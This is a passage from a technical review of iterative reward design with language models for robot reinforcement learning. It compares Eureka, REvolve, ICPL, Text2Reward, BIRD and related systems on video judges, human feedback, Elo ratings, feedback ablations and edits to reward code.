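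RDA was erratic on these two benchmarks, although it did better than REvolve on HumanoidBench. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that the visual judging caused the erratic results, since it is much easier to see whether a robot has pressed a button than whether it has washed a patient properly. The paper's human raters also had trouble judging force and speed from video, so a model with better visual perception might not solve the problem.

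Sometimes the camera angle completely hid the outcome, but the judge still scored the clips. People noticed the problem only when they looked at the clips, which the researchers then rendered again.

Claude Opus 5, the judge in BIRD, was also least accurate on the best policies. The researchers compared completion ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ratings differed from the score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor, middling or good. The judge was about as accurate as people on poor policies and slightly more accurate on middling ones, but its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42, on high-scoring policies.

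The judge's average error may have risen partly because it correctly didn't count flailing as walking. But the human raters objected to the flailing too, and their average error didn't rise. A large error doesn't necessarily spoil a ranking, since subtracting 0.4 from every good policy's score would leave those policies in the right order. The danger is that the judge's errors vary from clip to clip, and it becomes least precise as the policies improve and the search needs finer distinctions.

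*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a model that generates robot videos, found errors in the same direction. It tested GPT-5 on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes according to people. The model recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. If a policy truly succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, a judge with these error rates reports a success rate of

$$0.66s + 0.10(1-s) = 0.10 + 0.56s$$

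on average. Policies that succeed 80% and 90% of the time would appear to succeed 55% and 60% of the time, so about half the difference disappears.

With only three recordings per policy, as in RDA, the judge would count more successes for the worse of those two policies about 29% of the time, compared with 15% if it made no mistakes. This calculation assumes independent errors and yes-or-no verdicts. RDA may do better because its subtask scores carry more information.

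Accuracy also varies widely between tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on rating a robot's progress from one to five. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, but by only 0.31 on one group of videos. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data, was off by 0.91 on average and came 11th. The best average, 0.67, came from a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples of these ratings. Newer models may do better, but a good average wouldn't guarantee good judgment on a particular task.

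The prompt also affects the kind of error. According to *D&A* (2026), vision-language models often report progress in failed attempts because they assume the robot will succeed or that later frames must show more progress than earlier ones. When asked only for a progress score, leading models tend to give a yes-or-no verdict instead. To address this, the paper has the model describe what complete success would look like and what happens in the video before it gives a score. RDA and the Gran Turismo system already prompt for descriptions first, though neither project tested how much this helps.

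A more direct remedy is to give the judge the numbers it can't see, such as velocity when the task is about speed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends this, and the Gran Turismo comparison supports it. This remedy works only if the simulator or the robot's sensors record the right quantity, which for scratching an itch is the force where the tool touches the skin.

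## Using human feedback as the score

A person watching trained policies can help the search in two ways. They can choose which of two policies did better, and enough of these choices rank the candidates, which is all the search needs from a task score. They can also describe in words what the robot is doing wrong. These comments don't rank the candidates, but the language model can use them when it rewrites the reward.

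### Comments without a ranking

In Text2Reward's interactive version, human feedback consists only of comments. The model writes one reward function, a policy trains on it, and a person watches a video of the result. The next prompt contains the old code, a description of what the robot did and the person's advice. Each new reward function replaces the previous one, so no ranking is needed.

Xie and colleagues give a full example, in which a robot arm has to put one cube on top of another and let go. The first reward paid up to 1 per step for having the gripper at the cube, 1 for gripping it, and up to 1 for carrying it to the right place. A finished stack, with the cube still and released, paid 5. The trained arm stacked the cube but never let go, so the person wrote that it should release the cube after stacking it. The model then removed the incentive to keep holding on:

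| What the arm is doing | Reward per step before the comment | Reward per step after it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the cube 3 cm from its place | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Holding the cube in place | About 3 | About 0 |
| Has released the cube, which stays in place | 5 | 5 |

The first reward function already gave more reward for letting go of the cube than for holding it. The agent may never have discovered this, because a clumsy release that knocks the cube off earns 1 per step or less.

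The second policy succeeded only some of the time. Judging by the table, this may be because an arm that stops just short of the target still earns nearly 3 per step. The next comment was a request for a "denser reward", and the model added terms for approaching the target, holding the cube until it arrives, and opening the gripper afterwards. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when the first reward came from a prompt that included an expert's reward for another task. Without that example, the first rewards were worse and the comments helped less.

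Comments also helped with an ambiguous instruction. When Xie and colleagues told a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay with its torso the wrong way up from the user's point of view, and one sentence of feedback fixed this.

Text2Reward's best-known result used no human feedback. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on its rewards matched or beat policies trained on expert-written ones. Xie and colleagues tested human comments on only two tasks and wrote the comments themselves. They relied only on the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would, but they also asked for a denser reward, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to do. They didn't test whether the model would have done as well by rewriting the reward twice without advice, so the comments may not account for all of the improvement.

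### Teaching a humanoid to run properly

Eureka's score for the running humanoid measures only speed. To get a more natural gait, Ma and colleagues replaced the reward reflection with a person's text and had the model write one reward per round. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, and the second policy moved its legs alternately but kept its torso very low. The third hopped on one foot. In the fourth comment, the person responded to the code instead of the video and asked the model to restore an earlier penalty for a low torso that it had dropped.

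The person missed a mistake in the code. To stop the squat jumps, the model had added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, calculated from columns 54 and 55 of the observations. In the environment's code, those columns hold the forces in two joints, while the force-sensor readings start at column 75. The penalty applies only when a joint force is exactly zero, so it probably did almost nothing. The squat jumps stopped anyway, perhaps because of the other new terms, and nothing in the video suggested a bug.

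Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had not worked on the project. One showed the final policy trained with human comments, and the other showed the best policy from the ordinary Eureka search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. It also took only five rewards to produce, while the ordinary search could test up to 400.

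The loss of speed is unsurprising, since the ordinary search had selected only for speed. The vote shows that people can want something that $F$ leaves out. The vote is weaker evidence about the method, because all 20 students judged the same two policies, and another person's comments might have led to a worse gait.

### From choices to ratings

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) use people both to score policies and to give feedback on them. They tested their system on driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. The search trains 16 policies in each of seven generations. After each generation, ten people each compare 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips. For each pair, they pick the better clip or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was good and what needs work.

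A template turns the ticked boxes into sentences for the next prompt. In one example, the evaluators approved of a car's lane keeping and speed but not its steering. The reward already had a smoothness term, $e^{-T(s/0.1)}$, where $s$ is the spread of the last four steering actions and $T$ is a temperature. The language model revised this term by squaring the ratio $s/0.1$. With $T = 1$, squaring raises the term from 0.61 to 0.78 for gentle corrections ($s = 0.05$) and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.02 for erratic ones ($s = 0.2$). This matches the purpose given in the model's output, which was to tolerate small corrections and punish large swings.

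The choices become a fitness score through the Elo system, which comes from chess. Every policy starts with a rating of 1500. For policies A and B with ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, A's rating changes to

$$\sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A)$$

where $f$ is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Two new policies each have an expected result of 0.5, so the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. If a policy rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, its expected result is 0.76. It gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing, because a defeat is more surprising.

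The formula for $E_A$ is the Bradley-Terry model from the Gran Turismo system, with each policy's strength written as $10^{\sigma/400}$. Elo adjusts the ratings after each verdict instead of fitting them all at once, so the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings.

REvolve compares some policies across generations and updates all the ratings. If people instead marked each policy out of ten, they would have to keep revising their old marks as the policies improved.

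At the end, a new group of people compared the best policies from each method. "Auto" marks versions without human feedback. The Eureka version in the fourth row also received human choices and comments.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
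| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

In driving, REvolve is 76 points ahead of Eureka, which gives an expected result of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-76/400}} \approx 0.61$$

If ties are rare, people would prefer REvolve's driving over Eureka's about 61% of the time. Both methods used human feedback, so this difference reflects how they search. REvolve keeps several separate groups of reward functions, while Eureka builds only on the best one from the latest round.

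REvolve Auto ranks policies by a hand-written score instead of human feedback, and gives the model only training statistics. By the same formula, people would prefer the version with human feedback about 57% of the time in driving and 60% in each of the other two tasks. Eureka is also rated higher with human feedback than without it in all three tasks.

These differences are consistent but modest, and the ratings are noisy. When a rater prefers one of two equally rated policies, that single judgment moves their ratings 32 points apart, so the 11-point gap between REvolve and the human driver means very little. Hazra and colleagues could run only two seeds per search.

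REvolve also did better than REvolve Auto on the hand-written scores. Its best humanoid averaged a speed of 5.67 against 4.71, and its best driving reward scored 0.84 against 0.81. This is surprising because only REvolve Auto used those scores to rank its candidates. If it isn't luck, the comments probably helped more than the choices did. The experiment can't confirm this because REvolve Auto removes both.

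The near tie with the human driver applies only to the conditions in the clips. Hazra and colleagues also trained a car with REvolve's best reward in a setting with several other moving cars. The car lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the car's vision network sometimes fails to detect oncoming traffic.

### Picking the best and worst of six

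REvolve needs 1,400 human judgments for one search. In-Context Preference Learning (*ICPL*), by Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), needs far fewer. (This is a different team from the one behind Language to Rewards.) The loop resembles Eureka's and runs for five rounds, with six working rewards in each. A person watches a video for each reward and picks the best and the worst. The next prompt contains the rewards for those two videos, their component values and a history of earlier winners, but no score.

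Finding the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the best of the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

Yu, Tan and colleagues first tested this with simulated preferences. A program picked the policies with the highest and lowest task scores, so the choices contained no human error. They compared their method with Eureka, limited to six rewards per round, and with older methods, such as PEBBLE, that train a neural network to predict preferences. The table gives the best of five runs for each method.

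| Method | Comparisons | Ant, speed | Humanoid, speed | Robot hand, successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 |
| 30 rewards, no feedback | 0 | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| Eureka, with the task score | – | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 |
| ICPL, simulated preferences | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| ICPL, real people | 49 | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 |

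With simulated preferences, ICPL did about as well as Eureka, so knowing which policies were best and worst seems to be enough, and the actual scores add little. Its huge advantage over PEBBLE comes mostly from the language model, which already contains a lot of information about what running involves. Even thirty rewards written without feedback beat PEBBLE with 15,000 comparisons.

Real people did worse than the simulated ones on these three tasks, and on the humanoid they did hardly better than no feedback. Yu, Tan and colleagues count an improvement over no feedback on three of five tasks. The comparison between real and simulated people is not exact, because the searches with real people used GPT-4o and the simulated ones used an earlier GPT-4. The figures also come from the reward with the highest task score in each run, which was not necessarily the one the person liked best, so they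 show whether people's choices led the search to better rewards but not whether people could recognise the best one.

In the most interesting test, which had no task score, Yu, Tan and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real human. Most policies lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which gets the robot off the ground but looks wrong. A score based on height would have selected these policies, but the researchers found that they improved little in later rounds. In the first round, the volunteer passed over a robot that left the ground and picked one that stayed on the floor but seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

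Here the person chose a policy because it looked promising. A fixed task score can't capture that promise unless someone has already worked out what a promising failure looks like.

Twenty other volunteers then compared the final jump with one from a search without feedback, and 17 preferred ICPL's. The search without feedback had many chances to produce a good jump, since another volunteer picked its best from 180 rewards. If the twenty had voted at random, 17 or more would have chosen ICPL's jump only about 0.1% of the time. As with Eureka's humanoid, though, everyone judged the same pair of videos, so this good evidence about one jump is much weaker evidence that people would prefer the next jump ICPL produces.

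### What it costs to ask people

The systems differ enormously in how much they ask of people during one search:

| System | What people do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, stacking cubes | Comment | 2 comments |
| Eureka with human text | Comment | 4 comments |
| ICPL | Pick the best and worst | 49 comparisons |
| REvolve | Compare pairs and tick boxes | 1,400 comparisons |
| Gran Turismo | Comment on the agent that a model selected | 1 comment per round |

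If both clips in a pair play side by side, each evaluator can watch their 20 pairs in about 12 minutes, which should limit fatigue. REvolve's search needs 70 such sessions, or about 14 hours of watching in total.

Training takes much longer than watching the trained policies. One generation of the driving task needs about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors. Waiting is the greater inconvenience, because the search stops until people are available to give feedback, and they then wait while the next policies train. In ICPL, a volunteer waits several hours between rounds. With an automatic score, the whole search can run overnight without anyone present.

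People also disagree. In the Gran Turismo study, two people agreed on the better racing agent 78.5% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and each person misses it independently with the same probability, each person is right about 88% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 96% of the time. Adding evaluators is therefore a good way to reduce independent errors.

Ratings from several people are less useful when those people want different things. The two raters in the BIRD study agreed much less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether the robot had done the task. Averaging such opinions produces a compromise that may suit nobody. A single volunteer, as in the jumping experiment, has consistent preferences, but the resulting policy may please only that person.

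People can't judge some qualities from video. Yu, Tan and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows randomly chosen speed commands, because viewers can't see the commands and so can't tell whether the dog is obeying them. In REvolve's driving task, the target speed is between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, and few people could tell from a clip whether a car was doing 10 or 11. Yu, Tan and colleagues suggest combining human choices with a partial metric. For example, a program could check the speed while people judge the ride.

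In the Gran Turismo system, the video judge makes the comparisons, and a person watches only the winning agent and comments on it. This saves the person up to half an hour of watching per round.

This seems to be a sensible use of a person's time. When a model wrote the comments, seven of ten searches broke the limits on contact and leaving the track, compared with none when a person wrote them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. With the person's comments but without the judge's choices, two searches failed, so the comments mattered more than the choices, at least for clean racing.

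## What feedback helps the model rewrite a reward

A person who sees a humanoid hopping on one foot can tell the language model. Without a person, a program has to turn the training run into feedback the model can use, and systems do this in very different ways.

It is hard to tell whether such feedback works, because a search can improve without it. If a model wrote eight new rewards from the opening prompt each round and the program kept the best one so far, the best score would still tend to rise. Feedback helps only if the revised rewards are better, on average, than those the model would have written without it.

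### Reading a reward reflection

Ma and colleagues print the full reward reflection for a task in which two robot hands pass an object from one palm to the other. The search started from the benchmark's own reward:

$$R = e^{-0.2(50d + \theta)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the object to its target, and $\theta$ is the angle, in radians, between the object's orientation and the target orientation. The table shows the first, last and extreme values in each row.

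| Row | First | Last | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dist_reward` | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| `rot_reward` | 2.21 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.27 |
| Task score | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Episode length (steps) | 28 | 67 | 28 | 75 |

Despite their names, the first two rows contain $d$ and $\theta$ themselves, so lower is better. The distance halved, which means the agent learned to send the object in roughly the right direction. The angle did not change. A randomly oriented object would have an average angle of $\pi/2 + 2/\pi \approx 2.21$, so the agent had learned nothing about orientation. The task score peaked at 0.33 and then fell almost to zero.

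The model correctly picked out the flat row. Its written explanation described making the reward more sensitive to rotation and leaving the distance part alone, but its code halved the weight on rotation and raised the weight on distance, changing the reward from $e^{-10d - 0.2\theta}$ to $e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$.

The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%. The task score only checks whether the object is within 0.03 of its target, so making orientation matter less was probably the right change. This was also the best revision in its batch, so selection may have kept a mistake that happened to help. The reflection showed that the agent wasn't learning one component of the reward, but it didn't show whether the task needed that component.

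It also helps to check whether one component is much larger than the rest, as the velocity component was in the humanoid search. A large component may still give the agent little guidance. For example, one that adds 100 on every step, whatever the agent does, only encourages it to keep the episode going.

A reward component may stay near zero because the agent rarely meets its condition. In the kettle task, the reward for bringing the spout to the bucket stayed between −0.06 and 0.12, with an average of 0.03. It applied only when each hand's total finger distance from its handle was below 0.7, and the left hand's averaged 0.85 at the end of training. The code suggests that the hand stopped short because gripping both handles lowered the agent's reward unless the spout was already within 0.25 of the bucket. Once both hands were close enough, the term equalled $0.5 - 2x$, where $x$ is the distance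 from spout to bucket. The reflection and the code contain enough information to find this fault only when read together.

Another reason to report the reward's components, according to Ma and colleagues, is that the same reward can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. A training record can show how a particular learner responds to the reward, which can't be determined from the code alone.

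### What different systems report

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* classifies the feedback in the systems that BIRD implements. The table follows that classification and adds EROM and the 2023 self-refinement method, which are not in BIRD. Only LaRes and LIMEN report just a score. LaRes trains a group of agents that share their experience, and LIMEN also searches over what the agent observes.

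| Feedback for the rewrite | Systems |
|---|---|
| Task score only | LaRes, LIMEN |
| Task score and component values | Eureka, R\*, RF-Agent, REvolve without people |
| The same, plus example trajectories | CARD |
| The same as Eureka, plus video | EROM |
| Success rate and measures of behaviour | The self-refinement method |
| Ratings of subtasks, with reasons | RDA |
| Component values and written comments | Gran Turismo system |
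| Written comments only | Text2Reward's interactive version |

Most of these differences come from the teams' judgment rather than from experiments. The teams usually compared their whole system with Eureka, which also differed in other ways.

### Describing behaviour instead of components

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, described a similar loop a month before Eureka appeared. GPT-4 writes one reward at a time and can revise it up to five times. After each training run, a program samples 100 attempts and calls the reward "good" if at least 95% succeed. Otherwise, the model receives the verdict "bad", followed by details:

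- how many steps the reward took to converge, the average reward and the average episode length
- measures of behaviour chosen for the task, such as average speed in each direction
- the success condition and the success rate
- the feedback from earlier rounds

The feedback doesn't include the values of individual reward components, so the model has to infer from the robot's behavior which part of the reward caused it.

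In one task, a four-legged robot has to run straight ahead. An attempt succeeds if the robot maintains at least 2 m/s after the first 0.8 seconds, drifts less than 2 m sideways and doesn't fall. The first reward put too much weight on balance, so the robot moved slowly and succeeded 10% of the time. The model then raised the weight on speed and added a penalty for large joint movements, because one of the behaviour measures showed they were excessive. The success rate rose to 90%, then to 98% after the next revision strengthened the penalties.

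| Task | First draft | Final reward | Hand-written reward | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: catch a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Arm: balance a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Arm: push a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Four-legged robot: follow a set velocity | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Four-legged robot: run | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
| Four-legged robot: walk to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
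| Quadcopter: hover | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Quadcopter: cross a wind field | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadcopter: follow a set velocity | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

These are good results for a search that ran on a laptop. Song and colleagues conclude that the final rewards match or beat the hand-written ones on every task, although the one for pushing the ball did slightly worse. The team had tuned the learning settings for the hand-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

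The experiment didn't test revision without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from trying again. Two of the nine first drafts worked. If every later draft had the same two-in-nine chance, five more drafts would include a working one about 72% of the time. That predicts about five successes on the seven remaining tasks, and five of them did reach 95%. The calculation overstates the role of luck, because the tasks where the first draft failed are probably harder. The running robot's steady progress also looks more like repair than luck. Still, the success rates alone can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback.

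Someone also has to choose behaviour measures for each task, such as sideways speed or joint movement, whereas Eureka's components come from the reward function automatically.

### Adding pictures and video

A robot's odd way of moving can be obvious on video without showing up in the numbers. *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) adds images to Eureka in a method called EROM. The opening prompt includes an image of the robot standing idle. After each round, GPT-4V receives the usual reflection and 200 frames from a one-minute video of the best policy.

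Narin ran three tests on two of Eureka's running robots. In the full test, both systems ran for five rounds of eight rewards. In the video test, the model revised the same parent reward 32 times with the video and 32 times without it. In the image test, the model wrote 32 first drafts with the image and 32 without it. Each figure is the task score of the best reward, averaged over five training runs.

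| Test | Ant, with pictures | Ant, without | Humanoid, with pictures | Humanoid, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 7.27 | 3.68 | 5.26 | 4.21 |
| Video only | 6.13 | 3.38 | 5.42 | 4.81 |
| Image only | 6.38 | 1.76 | 3.17 | 5.33 |

Images helped in five of the six comparisons but made the humanoid's results much worse. The five training runs show how reliably training works with one reward, but not how much results would vary if the model wrote another batch of rewards.

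That variation seems large. On the humanoid, 32 first drafts without pictures or feedback produced a reward that scored 5.33, while a full Eureka search, with 40 drafts and four rounds of feedback, reached 4.21. So luck in the drafting can matter as much as the pictures. Narin, who had about $40 of model calls and one small graphics card, describes the findings as tentative.

The video test is still well designed, because both sets of revisions start from the same code and numbers. Comparing the averages of all 32 revisions instead of the two winners would have been much more informative.

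### Removing component values from Eureka

Ma and colleagues found that cutting the reflection down to the task score alone lowered the average human-normalised score across the nine Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%.

This test averages over Eureka's restarts instead of taking the best of five, because the average shows changes in the model's behaviour more clearly than the maximum does. That is sensible, since a single lucky search can hide a general decline.

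The loss was larger on tasks with more complicated robots. Ma and colleagues suggest that detailed feedback matters more when many parts of the robot's state have to interact in the reward. Balancing a pole on a cart involves four observed numbers and perhaps two reward components, so the score alone may be enough to find the problem, while the humanoid has 108 observed numbers and the robot hand has 211.

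The average is harder to interpret because one outlier can dominate human-normalised scores. If eight tasks stayed at 1 and the cabinet task fell from 12 to 6, the average would drop by 30%. Ma and colleagues mention limiting scores to between 0 and 3 only for their headline average, and they give no confidence interval for the 28.6%. But removing the components generally lowered scores on individual tasks, so one outlier is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

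### Testing thirty design choices

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* retested component feedback in an experiment on 30 design choices. The researchers used Eureka, RDA and CARD as baselines and measured the effect of switching on one choice at a time, or a small group of choices that only work together. For each choice, they left out any baseline where it would have no effect.

The nine tasks were six from Meta-World (inserting a peg, picking and placing, pushing, reaching, and opening and closing a window) and three from MuJoCo (Hopper, Reacher and Swimmer). Each combination of choice, baseline and task had five searches. The researchers measured effects with Glass's delta:

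$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average score with the choice} - \text{average score without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the baselines on that task}}$$

If searches usually reach a success rate of 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a choice that raises the average to 70% has a delta of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation allows averaging over tasks with different units, but it can make small gains look large on tasks that are nearly solved. If the standard deviation is only one point, a gain of half a point also has a delta of 0.5.

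The researchers averaged the deltas over baselines and tasks and calculated a 95% interval from the variation between tasks. Only four choices clearly helped. The table separates choices that change the model's input from those that change how the search scores and keeps rewards.

| What the choice changes | Clearly helped | No clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Summarised feedback; a history of four turns | Component values; numeric reflection; the score itself; behavioural analysis; the environment's source code; full dialogue history |
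| How the search scores and keeps rewards | Task success as the ranking measure; the checkpoint with the highest own reward | The highest score during training; repeated video judging; keeping 16 survivors; choosing parents from all rounds |

The ranking measure probably helps by improving selection. It could also help the rewriting, because Eureka gives the model the same score that it uses for ranking. But adding the score to the feedback had no clear benefit by itself, which suggests that the improvement comes from selection.

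The checkpoint rule changes which saved policy is used to evaluate each reward. In the task with two hands, the policy could sometimes catch the object midway through training but had almost lost the ability by the end. Using an earlier checkpoint can give such a reward a fairer score, and it may also make the feedback more useful, since the feedback then describes the policy at its best.

Summarised feedback and the longer history directly affect how the model rewrites a reward. Eureka normally shows the model only the latest winning reward. A history of four turns probably covers two rewards and their results, which lets the model compare them. Full dialogue history brought no clear benefit, so a longer history isn't necessarily better.

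The experiment tested summaries and numeric reflection separately, comparing results with and without each, but did not compare them with each other. It therefore gives only indirect evidence that a model makes better use of an interpretation than of rows of numbers.

One of the four may also be due to chance. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about 0.75 of them would still look helpful on average with 95% intervals.

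### General advice or specific findings?

Feedback prompts usually contain advice as well as data. Eureka's prompt, for example, gives the same advice in every round about what to do when a reward component stays flat. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated the advice from the data on small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a similar but harder task with a corridor and a locked room.

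Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward, and an agent trained on it for 500 episodes. If the result was poor, the model revised the reward, up to three times. Simple rules produced warnings, such as that the agent might be collecting reward without doing the task if the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. One early reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles.

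Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the feedback, with ten searches each:

| Feedback for the rewrite | DoorKey success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about this training run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the fixed list accounts for most of the improvement, although it contains no information about the training run. The further gain from specific warnings could be chance on both tasks. On DoorKey, that gain comes almost entirely from one search that ended at 1% without warnings. The other nine searches without warnings averaged about 97%, the same as the version with warnings. Specific warnings may rescue searches like the one that failed, but one case isn't enough to show this.

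If general advice accounts for most of the improvement, the model could receive it before writing the first draft. Wang and colleagues tested this with three models, giving each the same advice and description of the environment for the first draft and the revisions. The only additions for the revisions were the old code, its results and the warnings.

| Model | DoorKey, first draft | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, revised |
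|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but that can mean little when few searches change. For Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten searches improved and six ended exactly where they began, probably because the first draft was already good enough. With only four changes, all in the same direction, the test that Wang and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125. Correcting for six comparisons raises that minimum to 0.75, so the result could not have been significant however large the four improvements were.

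Selection also did well without any feedback to the model. Training briefly on each of three independent first drafts of the reward and keeping the best raised success on DoorKey from 58.3% to 92.3%.

### When feedback misleads

The warnings were misleading on two MuJoCo running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have no success flag, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. Because average rewards were around 2,000, it warned after every run that the agent was collecting reward without doing the task. The model responded by removing reward components that had been helping.

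The scores show less damage than this suggests. On HalfCheetah, revised rewards averaged 2,040, compared with 2,190 for first drafts, but the results varied by several hundred points between seeds. On Hopper, the revised rewards were slightly better. The edits are better evidence of harm, since they followed a warning that was always false.

Removing the same warning from KeyCorridor appeared to raise success from 71% to 100%, but each figure comes from only three searches. Wang and colleagues ran their default settings on this task in several experiments, and the averages ranged from 35% to 87%, so a difference of 29 points is not remarkable.

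### Why Eureka and BIRD disagree

Ma and colleagues found that performance fell substantially when the feedback left out the values of the reward components, but BIRD found no clear gain from including them. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ in several ways.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 from March 2023, while BIRD uses Claude Opus 5. GPT-4 wrote a humanoid reward that added the exponential of speed to the exponential of height, and it needed the training record to detect that one term swamped the other. A stronger model may catch this while writing the code. BIRD did not vary the model, so this explanation is untested.

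Reducing feedback lowered Eureka's scores most on complicated robots, but the BIRD ablation includes no humanoids or dexterous hands. Published methods had already nearly mastered three of the ablation's six Meta-World tasks, so no kind of feedback could raise those scores much.

On the MuJoCo tasks in the BIRD ablation, different rewards may give results too similar for better feedback to help much. Wang and colleagues trained five rewards with each of five seeds and estimated how much of the variation in results came from the choice of reward. It was 96% on DoorKey but only 19% on Reacher and 7% on Hopper, two of the tasks in the ablation. These estimates are rough, and the training setups differ.

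Without component values, Eureka's model has only the task score. RDA's model still has a written explanation for every subtask, and CARD's still has example trajectories. Component values may duplicate much of that information, so removing them should have a smaller effect on average across these systems than in Eureka alone.

An unclear effect may still be real, because these comparisons are imprecise. For a choice that applies to only one baseline, comparing two sets of five searches gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5} \approx 0.63$ standard deviations on each task, and averaging over nine tasks reduces this to about 0.21. The 95% interval then extends about 0.4 standard deviations in each direction, even if the true effect is the same on every task. Where searches have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a real gain of 5 points would usually go undetected. With three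 baselines, the interval narrows to about 0.24 standard deviations in each direction.

Given BIRD's results, component values are unlikely to give a current model a large, general benefit on fairly simple tasks. They could still give a small benefit, or a large one on harder robots.

A direct test would compare the two kinds of feedback without selection. Researchers would start with one parent reward and its training record, then ask the model for many revisions using the full reflection and an equal number using only the task score. They would train a policy on every revision and compare the averages. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation 80% of the time takes about 63 revisions of each kind. That means 126 policy trainings, about as many as three BIRD searches, and the test would have to be repeated with several parents.

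A third set of revisions could use a reflection with the component values swapped between rows. If these revisions worked as well as those made with the correct values, the model wouldn't be using the numbers. The test would be most informative on a humanoid or a robot hand with a current model, because Eureka's result implies a large gap there, while the explanation based on stronger models implies almost none.

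## How the reward code changes between rounds

The model responds to any kind of feedback by writing a new reward function, usually an edited copy of the best one from the previous round. Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The model's first reward had one term for the object's orientation and one for its distance from the nearest fingertip.

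### Three edits to one reward

The orientation term compares two quaternions, which are sets of four numbers that describe an orientation. Their dot product is 1 when they are identical and 0 when the object is half a turn from its target. The model raised one constant from 20 to 30:

```
rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
rotation = exp(-20 * rot_diff)     # before
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)     # after
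```

| Angle from target | 10° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Reward after | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Turning the object from 30° to 10° used to add 0.25 to the reward and now adds 0.34, so the agent has more reason to finish the rotation. But the reward now gives less guidance far from the target, where turning from 90° to 60° used to add 0.21 and now adds 0.12.

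This term also has a flaw that changing its constants cannot fix. Every orientation can be represented by two quaternions with opposite signs. If the simulator stores the one whose sign is opposite to the target's, a correctly oriented object has a dot product of −1 and receives almost no reward. Taking the absolute value of the dot product would fix this, but it would change the term's form.

The model did change the form of the distance term:

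```
distance = min_distance                 # before
distance = exp(-10 * min_distance)      # after
```

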